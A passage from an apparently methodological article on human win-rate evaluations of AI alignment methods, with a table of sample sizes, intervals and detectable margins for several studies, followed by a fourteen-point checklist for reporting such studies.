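| *MaPPO* | 5 per pair | About 1,000 units | – | 59.4% (56 to 62) | 4.4 points, or 9.9 with 200 prompts |
| *TUR-DPO*, dialogue | 2 | 200 items | Kappa 0.71 | 67.2% (61 to 74) | 9.9 points, or about 13 between two methods |
| *Convex Optimization for Alignment* | 107 | 107 choices among four | – | 39.1% (30 to 48) | 12 points above chance |
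| *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* | 3 | 150 majority votes | – | ± 8 points at an even split | 11.4 points |
| *TextSeal*, Arabic | 3 per pair | 382 votes with a winner | 44%, four options | 52.6% (48 to 58) | 7.2 points |
| *Command A* | About 65 | 800 samples | – | ± 3.5 points at an even split | 4.9 points |

The figures in the last column are calculated at 80 percent power. Only the DPO row allows for shared comparisons, and no row allows for differences between raters, so the true figures are larger, especially where three people made all the judgments. Most of these studies could detect a margin of about 10 points. A new training method usually has to beat an already optimized model, and improvements over such a model are often smaller than that.

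### A reporting checklist

Most of the calculations above were possible only because a paper happened to report the number needed. The following list covers what a reader needs to judge a win-rate study.

1. State the question, the population the raters stand for, how you recruited them, and whether any of them also produced training data.
2. Explain how you chose the sample size and which margin you wanted to detect. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) is a good model. Its researchers simulated the whole design beforehand, found that they needed at least 80 participants, and recruited 106.
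3. List every match-up, checkpoint and judge prompt that you tried, including the ones you left out of the main results, and say how you corrected for the number of tests.
4. For each match-up, give the number of raters, prompts and judgments, and the largest number of judgments by one person.
5. Give the counts of wins, losses and ties as whole numbers, with the rule for ties. If you used majority votes, give the win rate per judgment as well.
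6. Report raw agreement and the number of comparisons it comes from, separately for each match-up.
7. Give a 95 percent interval that allows for shared prompts and shared raters, and name the method. With fewer than about ten raters, say that the result applies to those raters.
8. Show each rater's personal win rate, without names. A row of 11 percentages would have settled most of the doubt about the DPO result.
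9. Report how often each model wrote the longer output, and the win rate when it did and when it didn't.
10. Give the smallest difference that the study could detect, even if the result was inconclusive.
11. Claim that two models are equally good only if you declared a margin in advance and the 90 percent interval lies inside it. State that margin as a win rate among the comparisons with a winner, and include control comparisons that the raters got right.
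12. If a model judge replaces people, report the difference between its win rate and theirs, with an interval, on the match-up in question.
13. Record exclusions, skipped comparisons and any early stopping, with the rules you set beforehand.
14. Publish the verdicts in a table with one row per judgment, giving an anonymous rater number, the prompt, the order of the outputs, their lengths and the choice. For 300 judgments, this is a file of a few kilobytes.
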